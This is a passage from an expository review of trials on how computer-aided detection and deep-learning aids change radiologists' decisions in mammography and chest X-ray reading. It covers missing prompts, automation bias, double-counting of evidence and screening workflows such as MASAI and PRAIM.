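Alberdi and colleagues paired each reader's two decisions about the same cancer and counted the pairs in which one was right and the other wrong. They did this because average miss rates do not show how many individual decisions changed.

| Aid's output | Right only with prompts | Right only without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 147 | 113 |
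| Incorrect | 73 | 89 |

Readers changed their decisions in 422 of 2,988 complete pairs, or about one in seven. Many of these changes probably had nothing to do with the prompts, because people who read the same film twice do not always reach the same decision. But this inconsistency should produce about as many changes for the better as for the worse, for both hard and easy cancers. A difference between rows in the balance of better and worse changes is therefore stronger evidence of the aid's influence than a difference in miss rates, which could reflect difficulty alone.

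When the aid was wrong, 89 of the changed decisions were worse with prompts and 73 were better, which gives odds of 1.22. When it was right, 113 were worse and 147 were better, for odds of 0.77. The ratio of the two odds is 1.58. If the correctness of the output made no difference, an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.027).

This is moderate evidence that correct output helped more than incorrect output, but it does not establish that incorrect output did harm. If we test each row separately and treat the decisions as independent, a split as uneven as 147 to 113 would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and one as uneven as 89 to 73 about a quarter of the time. The true uncertainty is larger, because each cancer contributes many decisions and a few unusual cancers could affect the totals. Alberdi and colleagues also compared marked and unmarked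 cancers using one value for each cancer, the change in its difficulty when readers had prompts. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

The clearest effect in the trial was on decisions about healthy patients. When the aid's output for a healthy patient contained no prompts, readers wrongly recalled the patient 15.5% of the time without the aid and 9.7% with it. Where the paired decisions differed, the one made with the aid was better in 103 pairs and worse in 42. Readers seem to have treated the absence of prompts as a sign that the patient was healthy. They were right about these patients, but the same habit could lead them to dismiss a cancer that the aid had not marked.

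Among healthy patients whose films the aid marked, the false recall rate rose slightly, from 18.9% to 20.0%. Few healthy patients had unmarked films, so this small rise almost cancelled the large fall in that group, and average specificity hardly changed.

### Individual marks on the films

Recall decisions don't show what the reader saw. A reader might overlook the tumour and still recall the patient because of a harmless shadow elsewhere, and this would count as a success in the trial. To check how often this happened, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the paper forms on which readers had marked each feature and rated how suspicious it was. They analysed 45 cancers, after excluding 14 that every reader had recalled in both sessions and one whose paperwork was no longer available.

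About 13.5% of recalls were for the wrong feature. There were 196 such recalls with the aid and 196 without it, but only 78 were common to both sessions. True detection rates were therefore lower than the trial's sensitivity figures. The exact share depends on how strictly analysts match a reader's mark to the tumour, and a single radiologist decided where the tumours were.

The forms also allowed a more precise test of the prompts. An expert had identified 82 features of malignancy on the films of these 45 patients, and the aid had correctly marked 48 of these features. When readers could see the prompts, the share who rated a correctly marked feature as suspicious rose by 2.0 percentage points. For the other 34, it fell by 3.7 points. Both changes were statistically significant, though the rise was only barely so. Across all 82 features, the share did not change significantly.

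False prompts had a larger effect, raising the share of readers who rated a harmless feature as suspicious by 4.9 points, compared with 2.8 points for correct prompts in the same analysis. The makers intended the prompts only to direct readers' attention, but a mark also made readers more suspicious of what they found there.

This analysis provides the trial's best evidence that readers did worse where the aid left a cancer unmarked. It measures their response to each feature, so a correct mark in one place does not hide the effect of a missing mark in another. But the evidence comes from the same readers and films as the earlier results, so it does not independently confirm them.

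### Difficulty and reader ability together

The 2005 paper also reported that prompts tended to help readers with cancers whose difficulty was below about 0.6 and hinder them with harder ones. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues extended this analysis to examine whether the effect also depended on the reader's skill.

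They measured a reader's *discriminating ability*, s, from the unaided session:

s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls healthy patients as often as patients with cancer scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, averaging 0.57. Sensitivity alone would measure skill poorly, because a reader could get perfect sensitivity by recalling everyone.

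The researchers then used *logistic regression* to estimate the probability p that a reader of ability s recalls a cancer of difficulty d. This method fits an equation to the odds of a recall, on a logarithmic scale, so that the estimated probability always stays between 0 and 1. A simple version would be

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b d + c s + e d s

where the data determine a, b, c and e. The last term allows the effect of difficulty to vary with the reader's ability. Povyakalo and colleagues used transformed versions of d and s and also allowed squares, cubes and more complicated products. A stepwise procedure chose among these terms, adding one only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

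They fitted one equation to the aided decisions and another to the unaided ones, and defined the aid's estimated impact as the difference:

impact(d, s) = p_aided(d, s) − p_unaided(d, s)

A positive impact means prompts make a recall more likely. For a reader of ability 0.51 and a cancer of difficulty 0.28, the estimated probability of a recall rises from 0.663 to 0.750 with prompts. For a reader of ability 0.758 and a cancer of difficulty 0.50, it falls from 0.735 to 0.510.

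The researchers used a plot of these estimates to divide the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. They then measured the effect of prompts in the actual decisions. Prompts raised sensitivity by 0.016 (confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028) for the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers. Prompts lowered sensitivity by 0.145 (confidence interval 0.034 to 0.257) for the 6 most discriminating readers on the 15 harder cancers.

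The paper also gives the sensitivity of each group of readers without prompts, and of the aid alone.

| | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, unaided | 0.898 | 0.293 |
| 6 most discriminating readers, unaided | 0.922 | 0.404 |
| Aid alone | 0.822 | 0.267 |

The aid was most reliable on cancers that both kinds of reader usually found on their own. It found only about one in four of the harder cancers, where readers most needed help. On those, it did no better than the less discriminating readers and apparently worse than the best readers, though the latter difference was not significant with so few cancers.

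The paper's figures for the aid are slightly inconsistent. The sensitivities in the table correspond to 37 of the easier cancers and 4 of the harder ones, a total of 41. Elsewhere the paper reports that the aid correctly marked 45 cancers, which agrees with the 2005 counts. If 45 is right and only one of the table's figures is wrong, the aid marked either 41 of the 45 easier cancers or 8 of the 15 harder ones. Its sensitivity would then be 0.911 for easier cancers and 0.267 for harder ones in the first case, or 0.822 and 0.533 in the second. Either way, the aid does much worse on the harder cancers, but the gap could be anywhere from 29 to 64 percentage points.

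### How strong the evidence of harm is

A fall of 0.145 in the sensitivity of the best readers would be a serious side effect, but the estimate comes from very few decisions. Six readers judging 15 cancers made about 90 decisions in each session, so the fall amounts to about 13 extra misses. The gain for the other readers on easier cancers is much smaller as a rate, but it comes from nearly 2,000 decisions and amounts to about 32 fewer misses. Since all the readers together made 17 fewer misses with the aid, the changes in the other two combinations of readers and cancers must have nearly cancelled out.

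The researchers also chose the dividing lines after seeing where the estimated effects were largest. The same procedure would have picked out some group that appeared to do worse with prompts even in data with no real differences between readers. The confidence intervals do not account for this. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and acknowledge that the original trial team found no evidence that the aid affected able and less able readers differently.

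Picking out the best readers by their unaided results has a further problem, because some of them will have had a lucky session and would probably do worse in the other session with or without prompts. The 2008 analysis reduced this problem by measuring ability over both sessions, and still estimated that prompts made the most effective 10–20% of readers worse at recognising cancer features of moderate difficulty. This makes luck a less likely explanation, although both analyses used the same readers and cancers.

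If the effect was real, its cause is unclear. The aid may have misled readers into dismissing difficult cancers that it failed to mark, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest harm that Povyakalo and colleagues estimated was for cancers that the aid had marked correctly. When they fitted their equations to those cancers alone, the estimated probability of a recall fell from 0.705 to 0.277, an impact of −0.428, for a reader of ability 0.758 and a cancer of difficulty 0.46. For the cancers that the aid missed, the worst estimate was −0.160.

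A cancer could count as "correctly marked" even if the aid left some of the cancerous areas unmarked, and a reader could have taken a missing prompt in one of those areas as reassurance. But the 2008 estimate of harm to the best readers concerned individual features that the aid had marked, so this does not explain it.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest instead that prompts may distract the most effective readers, or that these readers may see so many false prompts that a mark on a slightly suspicious feature makes them less suspicious of it. In his conference talk, Alberdi said that the better readers were at telling cancers from healthy cases without the aid, the less likely incorrect marks were to change their responses. Skilled readers who have learned to disregard false marks might also disregard some correct ones, but the trial did not test this.

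Chance may be a better explanation for the −0.428. Only one of the 50 readers had an ability above 0.75, so the estimate lies at the edge of the data, where a fitted curve is least reliable. The confidence intervals for the two probabilities are also wide, at 0.499 to 0.852 without prompts and 0.145 to 0.464 with them. Povyakalo and colleagues repeated their comparison of actual decisions separately for the cancers the aid had marked correctly and those it had missed, and found no significant effect on the sensitivity of the six best readers for either set.

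The six readers did significantly worse with prompts on the interval cancers, by 0.12 on average (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). The trial had already identified the interval cancers, so the researchers did not have to choose a difficulty threshold for this comparison. However, they chose the six readers after seeing the results. A new trial could test the claim properly by measuring readers' ability in advance and including many more of the most able readers.

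### Other mixes of cancers

Opposite effects that cancel out in one trial may not cancel out elsewhere. The 2005 paper concludes that in ordinary screening, with different readers and cases, the net effect of the aid could be positive, negative or zero. Readers could also respond differently in ordinary screening because the conditions differ. In the trial, a third of the patients had cancer, and readers worked alone without earlier mammograms or medical records. In UK screening, the two readers of a patient's films often discussed the decision.

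On average, prompts lowered readers' miss rate by 0.016 on cancers that the aid marked, but the miss rate was 0.023 higher with prompts on cancers that the aid missed. If these effects stayed the same in another group of cancers, a rough estimate is that the harm would equal the benefit when the aid missed about 40% of them (0.016 / 0.039). The aid missed 25% of the cancers in the trial, so on average it did slightly more good than harm.

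But it missed only 10% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 55% of the interval cancers. On these assumptions, prompts would reduce misses by about 1.2 percentage points for cancers found by screening and increase them by about 0.6 points for interval cancers. Both effects are too small for a trial of this size to confirm.

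## What readers do with cancers the aid leaves unmarked

Only four or five cancers in the UK trial were on films without any prompts, too few to show how readers respond to such films. In two follow-up experiments published in 2004, Alberdi and colleagues used films where the aid had missed most of the cancers. Readers with prompts recalled far fewer of the patients with these cancers than other readers did without prompts. But the two groups also differed on films where a missing prompt could not be the reason, which weakens the evidence that missing prompts caused the difference. Studies in which the same radiologists read with and without prompts suggest that missing prompts lead readers to miss some cancers, but that the effect is smaller than in these experiments.

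### Two groups of readers and one set of films

The makers of the ImageChecker supplied films from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. Of those 30, the aid had marked the tumour in 10, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in the other 9.

The 20 readers who judged the films with prompts had all taken part in the UK trial, where the aid marked three-quarters of the cancers, and nobody told them that it would do worse this time. They recalled 52% of the patients with cancer, compared with 76% for readers with prompts in the trial. Of the nine unmarked cancers, seven were each missed by at least 18 of the 20 readers, including two that all 20 missed.

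The 19 other readers, who judged the same films without prompts, recalled 68% of the patients with cancer, a higher share than the aided group. Readers in ordinary practice usually recall about 80%, so the films were hard.

Six of the most experienced unaided readers then reviewed the cancers again, knowing where each tumour was. Based on their comments, the researchers decided that six of the cancers, all missed by the aid, were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those cancers, sensitivity was 61% for the aided group and 73% for the unaided group.

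Some of the six cancers may have been visible. The published averages imply that unaided readers recalled these patients about 45% of the time, although they recalled only 14% of healthy patients. Aided readers recalled the six patients less than half as often, so excluding them narrows the gap between the groups.

The next table shows how often each group recalled the remaining patients. The last column gives the aided readers' odds of recalling a patient divided by the unaided readers' odds.

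| Films | Aided readers recall | Unaided readers recall | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (9) | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Cancer, unmarked (5) | 33% | 54% | 0.42 |
| Healthy, with false prompts (12) | 8% | 13% | 0.58 |
| Healthy, unmarked (18) | 6% | 12% | 0.47 |

Some of the aided readers seem not to have noticed how badly the aid was doing. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five said the prompts were more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

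### How much of the gap the prompts explain

The gap between the groups was largest for unmarked cancers, at 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for wrongly marked cancers and 9 for correctly marked ones. Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Alberdi and colleagues concluded that the films' difficulty and the aid's errors had both contributed to the aided group's poor results.

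Percentage points can be misleading here because the groups of films differ in difficulty. If readers become slightly less willing to recall anyone, they will still recall nearly all the patients with obvious tumours but will fail to recall many whose films are doubtful. The gap will then be widest for the hardest cancers, even if the prompts have no effect.

Comparing odds allows for this better. The odds that a reader recalled a patient with an unmarked cancer were 33 to 67 (0.49) with the aid and 54 to 46 (1.17) without it, a ratio of 0.42. But the ratio is close to a half for every group of films in the table, including those with correct prompts. A missing prompt cannot explain why aided readers also recalled fewer of the patients whose cancers the aid had marked, or fewer of the healthy patients whose films had false prompts. The simplest explanation is that the aided group was less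 willing to recall anyone. The aid may also have had an extra effect on unmarked cancers, but the sample is too small to tell.

The two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers could not assign readers at random, because they planned the unaided readings only after seeing the aided results. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but the aided group had 12 radiologists and the unaided group had 6. Aided readers also had a printed copy of the films to write on, while unaided readers had only a diagram of the breasts. Having the aid may also have made readers less willing to recall patients, whatever it marked.

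Only five unmarked cancers remained after the exclusions, and one of them accounted for about half of the aided readers' recalls among those five. The significance tests compare readers, so they do not show whether the result would be similar with other unmarked cancers.

### How a missing prompt could mislead a reader

One possible explanation is that readers search less thoroughly when they have an aid. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues describe experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which students did monitoring tasks like those of a pilot. Although the students knew that their computer aid sometimes failed and that their other instruments never did, many followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Skitka and colleagues thought the students had become less vigilant. A reader who sees no prompts on a film might similarly stop looking too soon.

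Another explanation is that the reader sees the tumour, is unsure about it, and takes the missing prompt as a sign that it is harmless. This reader would be using the aid to classify features as well as detect them. Alberdi and colleagues (2005) found no evidence that readers searched less thoroughly in the trial or the two experiments, though they could not exclude it. They did have evidence that readers used prompts to help classify features.

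This evidence came from observers who watched readers for about a month, in trial sessions and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud as they went through the films. One reader, looking at films of a woman with dense breasts, said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that she would probably recall the patient because the aid had marked the feature. The observers also saw readers use a missing prompt as a reason not to recall someone.

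Readers gradually formed expectations about what the aid would mark. They often said they had expected a particular prompt, and sometimes dismissed it because they had already judged the feature harmless. Readers who expect the aid to mark a feature have more reason to feel reassured when it does not, but their expectations may be wrong.

The handbook chapter also suggests that readers who know prompts are coming may provisionally pass a doubtful film, intending to reconsider if the aid marks something. If the aid misses the tumour, they have no reason to reconsider. The missing prompt has not changed their minds, because they had already passed the film. They have followed the recommended procedure, but working alone they might have recalled the same patient. This could explain why the aided group recalled fewer healthy patients as well as fewer patients with cancer. It does not explain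 the lower recall of correctly marked cancers, because the prompts should have led readers to reconsider those.

The forms that readers filled in during the UK trial help a little in choosing between these explanations. In the 2008 analysis by Alberdi and colleagues, readers with prompts were less likely to rate an unmarked cancerous feature as suspicious, and 4.7 percentage points less likely to record it on the form at all. Rating the features as less suspicious would not by itself have reduced the number recorded, so readers either missed some of them or saw them and dismissed them without writing anything down. The forms don't show which, but a study that tracked readers' eye movements might.

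The forms also show that readers looked where the aid pointed. Prompts on harmless features made readers 12.3 points more likely to record the feature, but only 4.9 points more likely to rate it as suspicious. Readers therefore seem to have examined many of these features and correctly judged them harmless. When the aid correctly marked a cancerous feature, readers were only 1.6 points more likely to record it.

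### When reassurance is reasonable

Readers in the trial were right to take some reassurance from a film with no prompts. A third of all patients had cancer, but only about 17% of those whose films had no prompts did. The presence of prompts was less informative, because most healthy patients' films had false ones. About 36% of patients whose films had at least one prompt had cancer, which is hardly more than the overall rate.

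This habit was riskier for the readers who took it into the follow-up experiment, where 9 of the 27 unmarked films showed cancer. An unmarked film there was about twice as likely to show cancer as one in the trial.

Even when the aid performs as usual, the absence of a mark may reassure readers too much about doubtful features. Suppose a reader sees 100 shadows of a kind that is cancer 30% of the time, and the aid never marks the harmless ones. If the aid marks 90% of the cancers, 3 of the 73 unmarked shadows are cancer, or about 4%. But if it marks only 40% of cancers that look like this, 18 of the 88 unmarked shadows are cancer, or about 20%. A reader who knows only the aid's overall sensitivity of 90% will underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

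Shared difficulty also causes harm when readers treat a missing prompt as a second opinion. They are most likely to want one on features they find hard to judge. If the aid is also less reliable on these features, a missing prompt is only weak evidence that no cancer is present. It would be stronger evidence where any tumour would be obvious, but readers don't need it in those cases.

False reassurance from the aid may harm good readers more than weak ones. The handbook chapter also describes a study by Galletta and colleagues of people using spelling and grammar checkers. Errors the software missed did more harm to people with stronger verbal skills than to those with weaker ones. A likely reason is that skilled people would have caught more of those errors on their own. In the model's terms, their unaided failure rate u(x) is lower, so the same aided failure rate w(x) means more harm.

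The makers' warning against dismissing unmarked findings will not help readers who don't realise they are doing so. In 2005, Alberdi and colleagues doubted that people could ignore missing prompts completely, or that they should if missing prompts are informative. They suggested teaching readers a simple procedure for giving a missing prompt roughly the right weight. The procedure would have to account for the type of feature, because the aid's sensitivity varies so much between types. They also suggested occasionally adding made-up cases with wrong output to readers' normal work, to remind them of the kinds of error the aid makes.

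### The same radiologists with and without prompts

Stephen Taplin and colleagues in Seattle avoided the main weakness of the 2004 experiments by having the same 19 radiologists read the same films with and without an aid, six months apart. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that they chose 341 mammograms from more than 56,000 taken in ordinary screening between 1996 and 1998. Of the women screened, 114 were diagnosed with cancer within a year, 113 were diagnosed in the following year, and 114 remained free of cancer for two years.

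The aid made almost no difference to readers' average sensitivity, which for cancers diagnosed within a year was 63.2% without the aid and 62% with it. But its effect on the detection of visible tumours depended on whether it had marked them.

| Visible tumours, diagnosed within a year | Sensitivity without aid | Sensitivity with aid |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the aid | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Left unmarked | 37.4% | 30.1% |

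The difference between the two changes was statistically significant, and the cancers diagnosed in the second year showed a similar pattern. Here the ratio of aided to unaided odds is about 1.03 for marked tumours and 0.72 for unmarked ones. Unlike the 2004 readers, these radiologists were no less likely to recall patients with marked tumours when they used the aid. A general reluctance to recall people would have reduced recalls for both kinds of tumour, so these results are much better evidence that missing prompts do harm.

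The results are also clear evidence that the tumours the aid misses are harder for radiologists to find. Without prompts, the radiologists missed 62.6% of the tumours that the aid would leave unmarked and only 17.3% of those it would mark. With the aid, the two rates were 69.9% and 16.9%, which gives a dependence index of 0.530. The index was already 0.453 without the aid, so only 0.077 can be due to how the radiologists responded to its output.

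Most of that response was harmful. Correct output reduced misses by 0.4 percentage points, while missing prompts increased them by 7.3 points, so the aid would do more good than harm only if it left fewer than about 5% of these tumours unmarked. In the UK trial, it missed a quarter of the cancers. The 5% threshold is very uncertain because the true benefit of correct output may be zero or several times the estimate.

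The aid slightly improved the Seattle radiologists' specificity. This would be expected if they found the absence of prompts reassuring, as the readers in the UK trial did.

Zheng and colleagues went further and altered the prompts, according to the handbook chapter. Seven radiologists read digitised mammograms under five conditions, one without prompts and four with different rates of missing and false prompts. When more prompts were missing and more were false, the radiologists missed significantly more cancers in areas without prompts. The researchers controlled which cancers had prompts, so it is less likely that the radiologists missed these cancers only because they were hard for both the aid and people to detect. But false prompts increased along with missing ones, so part of the effect could be due to distraction by the false prompts.

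Radiologists in a clinic may respond differently to missing prompts. Two-thirds of the women in the Seattle set had cancer, and the radiologists knew that their decisions would not affect any patients.

### Older detection software in US clinics

The first generation of these aids spread quickly in the US once the public insurer Medicare agreed to pay for their use in 2002. By 2012, radiologists were using an aid to read 83% of the screening mammograms in data studied by Lehman, Miglioretti, Buist and colleagues (described in Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2015). The software still produced about three false marks per screening test. Several large studies compared results with and without it, but they mostly reported averages over all cancers, which do not separate the effects of correct prompts from those of missing ones.

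Some studies in ordinary practice did find a benefit from the aid. In *Screening mammograms* (2006), radiologists found 105 cancers before looking at the aid's prompts and another 8 afterwards, an increase of 7.6%. They recalled 199 more women to find those 8. The aid marked only 86 of the 113 cancers, so the radiologists presumably found the other 27 without its help.

The order of reading makes this result hard to compare with the experiments. If radiologists record a decision to recall someone before they see the prompts, a missing prompt is less likely to change it. The design may also exaggerate the benefit, because the radiologists knew during the first reading that prompts were coming. If they passed some doubtful films because they expected a second look, they may have recalled some of those eight patients without the aid.

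Fenton and colleagues (2007) avoided this problem by comparing screening before and after clinics adopted an aid. Their study covered more than 200,000 women at 43 US centres, as Alberdi and colleagues note, though only seven adopted an aid during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by nearly a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant, and there were only 156 cancers after the change.

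False recalls rose, whereas reassurance from missing prompts would have reduced them. The increase better fits the aid's intended use, because radiologists who use prompts only to add recalls, and who see several false prompts on most films, will recall more healthy women. Unmarked films could still have reassured radiologists, but if so, this affected recalls less than the false prompts did.

The change was much smaller in a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms taken at 90 centres between 1998 and 2006. At centres that adopted an aid, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician. Radiologists may have learned to ignore more of the false prompts, or the software may have improved.

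Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when the aids were more familiar, and found no benefit either. Sensitivity was 85.3% with an aid and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms in both groups. Different radiologists and clinics contributed to the two groups, so the researchers also analyzed the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without the aid. Their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with the aid (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). The interval is wide, and half of these radiologists used the aid for at least 93% of their mammograms. The few they read without it may have been unusual in ways the analysis did not adjust for.

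## Radiologists working with deep-learning aids

The aids in the older mammography trials put false marks on the films of most healthy women. Newer aids use *deep learning*, in which a large neural network learns to recognise disease from many thousands of labelled images. Some of these newer aids are more accurate than most radiologists.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether shared failures become less of a problem as aids improve and have fewer chances to mislead people. Radiologists reading chest X-rays gained nothing on average from an aid that outperformed 78% of them. Breast screening with deep-learning aids finds more cancers than screening without them, but one of these aids gives its top score to fewer than half of the cancers that screening misses.

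### Chest X-rays with an accurate aid

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without CheXpert, an aid trained on 224,316 X-rays. Both the evidence and the aid are older than the paper's latest version, which dates from August 2026. The same researchers and two colleagues published an analysis of much of the data in March 2024, and CheXpert dates from 2019.

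CheXpert gives a probability for each of several conditions but does not mark the image. The radiologists in the experiment then entered their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The X-rays came from 324 patients at Stanford's hospital. Radiologists saw them alone, with the aid, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

The researchers used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, with 15 different patients under each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the aid and then again with it.

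Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers. A condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. This standard can hide shared failures, because a condition that all five experts overlooked counted as absent, and a radiologist and an aid that both overlooked it would have counted as right.

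The main results cover two broad conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The aid's AUC was 0.85. When radiologists could see its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the aid's shrank by 18%, but their probabilities were no closer to the experts' on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the aid did not use, reduced their error by 4%.

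*Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies of three-dimensional mammograms, also found no significant improvement when either junior or senior radiologists had deep-learning assistance.

As in the UK mammography trial, the average for chest X-rays hid both gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the aid when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The aid also helped in cases where the radiologist had been unsure without it, and did harm where the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

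Radiologists reading without the aid also tended to have difficulty with the same cases as the aid. When the aid gave a lower probability to a patient who had a condition, or a higher one to a patient who did not, the radiologists tended to do the same. This is part of the reason that combining the aid's prediction with a radiologist's answer has limited potential. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination would have an AUC of 0.88, only slightly above the aid's 0.85.

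### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who combined all the evidence correctly could not do worse on average with the aid than without it, because they could always disregard it. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to their answers:

ln(odds with aid) = b × (evidence from the aid) + d × ln(odds without aid)

The odds are the odds that the patient has the condition. The evidence from the aid is the logarithm of how many times more likely its output is for a patient with the condition than for one without. Someone who combines evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the aid's evidence adds to their own.

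In the best-fitting version of the model, b = 0.26, d = 0.88, and radiologists treated the aid's evidence as independent of their own. They therefore gave the aid far too little weight and did not allow for the fact that its evidence came from the same X-ray as theirs.

The second mistake can shift a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has noticed a shadow thinks there is a 50% chance that this patient has it. The aid estimates 30%. Taken alone, that is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate, and with the estimated weights the radiologist's probability rises to about 59%. But the aid analysed the same shadow and still estimated only 30%, so the radiologist should probably have become less confident.

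When the aid gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own probabilities, although they should have lowered them. Giving the aid too little weight cannot explain this, because they would then have lowered their probabilities, but not by enough.

In Kong and colleagues' model, described earlier, double-counting can make decisions worse, but their data could not show precisely how often people do it. The radiologists' answers are stronger evidence of double-counting, although they depend on how the researchers estimated what each radiologist already knew. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, hospitals should give most cases either to a radiologist without the aid or to the AI alone.

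### Which errors and which radiologists

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 of the same radiologists assessed 15 conditions in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They measured error as the distance between the probability a radiologist gave and the experts' average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the aid's benefit as the reduction in this error.

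| Aid's error (points) | Benefit to radiologists (points) |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.7 |
| 20–40 | −1.5 |
| 40–60 | −3.6 |
| 60–80 | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 |

About 25 accurate predictions were needed to offset the harm from one error of over 80 points. Such errors were rare, occurring in 371 readings, compared with 176,130 readings in the top row of the table.

All the errors of over 80 points were overestimates, so these results are mostly about false alarms. When the aid's probability was too low by up to 60 points, radiologists did slightly better with it than without it. When the probability was 60 to 80 points too low, the closest equivalent to a missed cancer, the estimated benefit was −3.6, but the confidence interval ran from −9.5 to 2.4. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how radiologists respond when an accurate aid misses serious disease.

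Yu and colleagues also asked whether weaker radiologists gained more from the aid. Comparing each radiologist's benefit with their unaided error would be misleading because of *regression to the mean*. Radiologists who had bad luck with the unaided cases would probably do better next time anyway, and the improvement would look like a benefit of the aid.

The researchers measured each radiologist's unaided error on one set of patients and the aid's benefit on a different set, so that luck with the first set could not affect the results for the second. With separate sets, unaided error did not significantly predict benefit. When they deliberately used the same patients for both measurements, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points of extra benefit, and this false relationship was highly statistically significant.

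This false relationship shows how easily chance could have produced Povyakalo and colleagues' finding that mammography prompts harmed the best readers, though it does not refute the finding.

The same problem affects the comparison by radiologists' confidence. Agarwal and colleagues appear to have used each unaided answer both to sort the cases and as the baseline. A radiologist who correctly gave a healthy patient a 2% probability of disease can hardly improve on a second reading, while one who answered 50% can improve a lot. Even a useless aid would then seem to help unsure radiologists and harm confident ones. The comparison by the aid's probability does not have this weakness.

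Radiologists probably do differ in how much they benefit from deep-learning aids. Yu and colleagues adjusted for chance by pulling each person's estimated benefit towards the group average. After this, the half who benefited most still gained 0.5 points on average and the other half lost 0.4. But years of experience, specialist training in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. According to Agarwal and colleagues, later work by Martin (2026) found larger gains among people who were better at judging their own accuracy.

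### How screening programmes use the aid

Some breast screening programmes use a deep-learning aid to decide how many radiologists read each examination, so the aid can affect the result without changing anyone's opinion of an image.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with an aid called Transpara. The aid scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports that using the aid reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which implies that about 12% of examinations scored 10.

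In PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, two radiologists still read every examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the study's aid, Vara MG, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The aid tags the examinations it rates least suspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For those it rates most suspicious, a "safety net" appears only if the radiologist has judged the examination unsuspicious. It shows the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

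A third arrangement hides the aid's output until the radiologists have decided. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the aid's results. If they or the aid found the examination suspicious, it went to a conference for discussion.

| Study | When radiologists see the aid's output | What happens to a cancer with a low score |
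|---|---|---|
| MASAI | While reading | One radiologist reads it instead of two |
| PRAIM | "Normal" tag before reading, safety net after | Two radiologists read it, but one or both may see the tag |
| ScreenTrustCAD | After both have decided | Two radiologists read it as usual |

In MASAI, a low score can cause a missed cancer even if the radiologist ignores it, because the scan is then read by one radiologist instead of two. Suppose a randomly chosen radiologist misses a certain kind of cancer with probability u, and two radiologists miss it only if both do so, independently. Removing one radiologist raises the probability of a miss from u² to u, an increase of u(1 − u). The increase is about 5 percentage points if radiologists miss the cancer 5% or 95% of the time, and 25 points if they miss it half the time. The aid therefore does the most harm when it gives low scores to cancers that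 radiologists miss about half the time.

Lång (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. MASAI's arrangement should lose only part of that gain, because two radiologists still read the examinations with the top score, which include most of the cancers.

### The Swedish results

The trial's interim analysis covered 80,033 women. Radiologists with the aid found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference just missed statistical significance. For the full trial, the European position paper gives rates of 6.4 with the aid and 5.0 without it.

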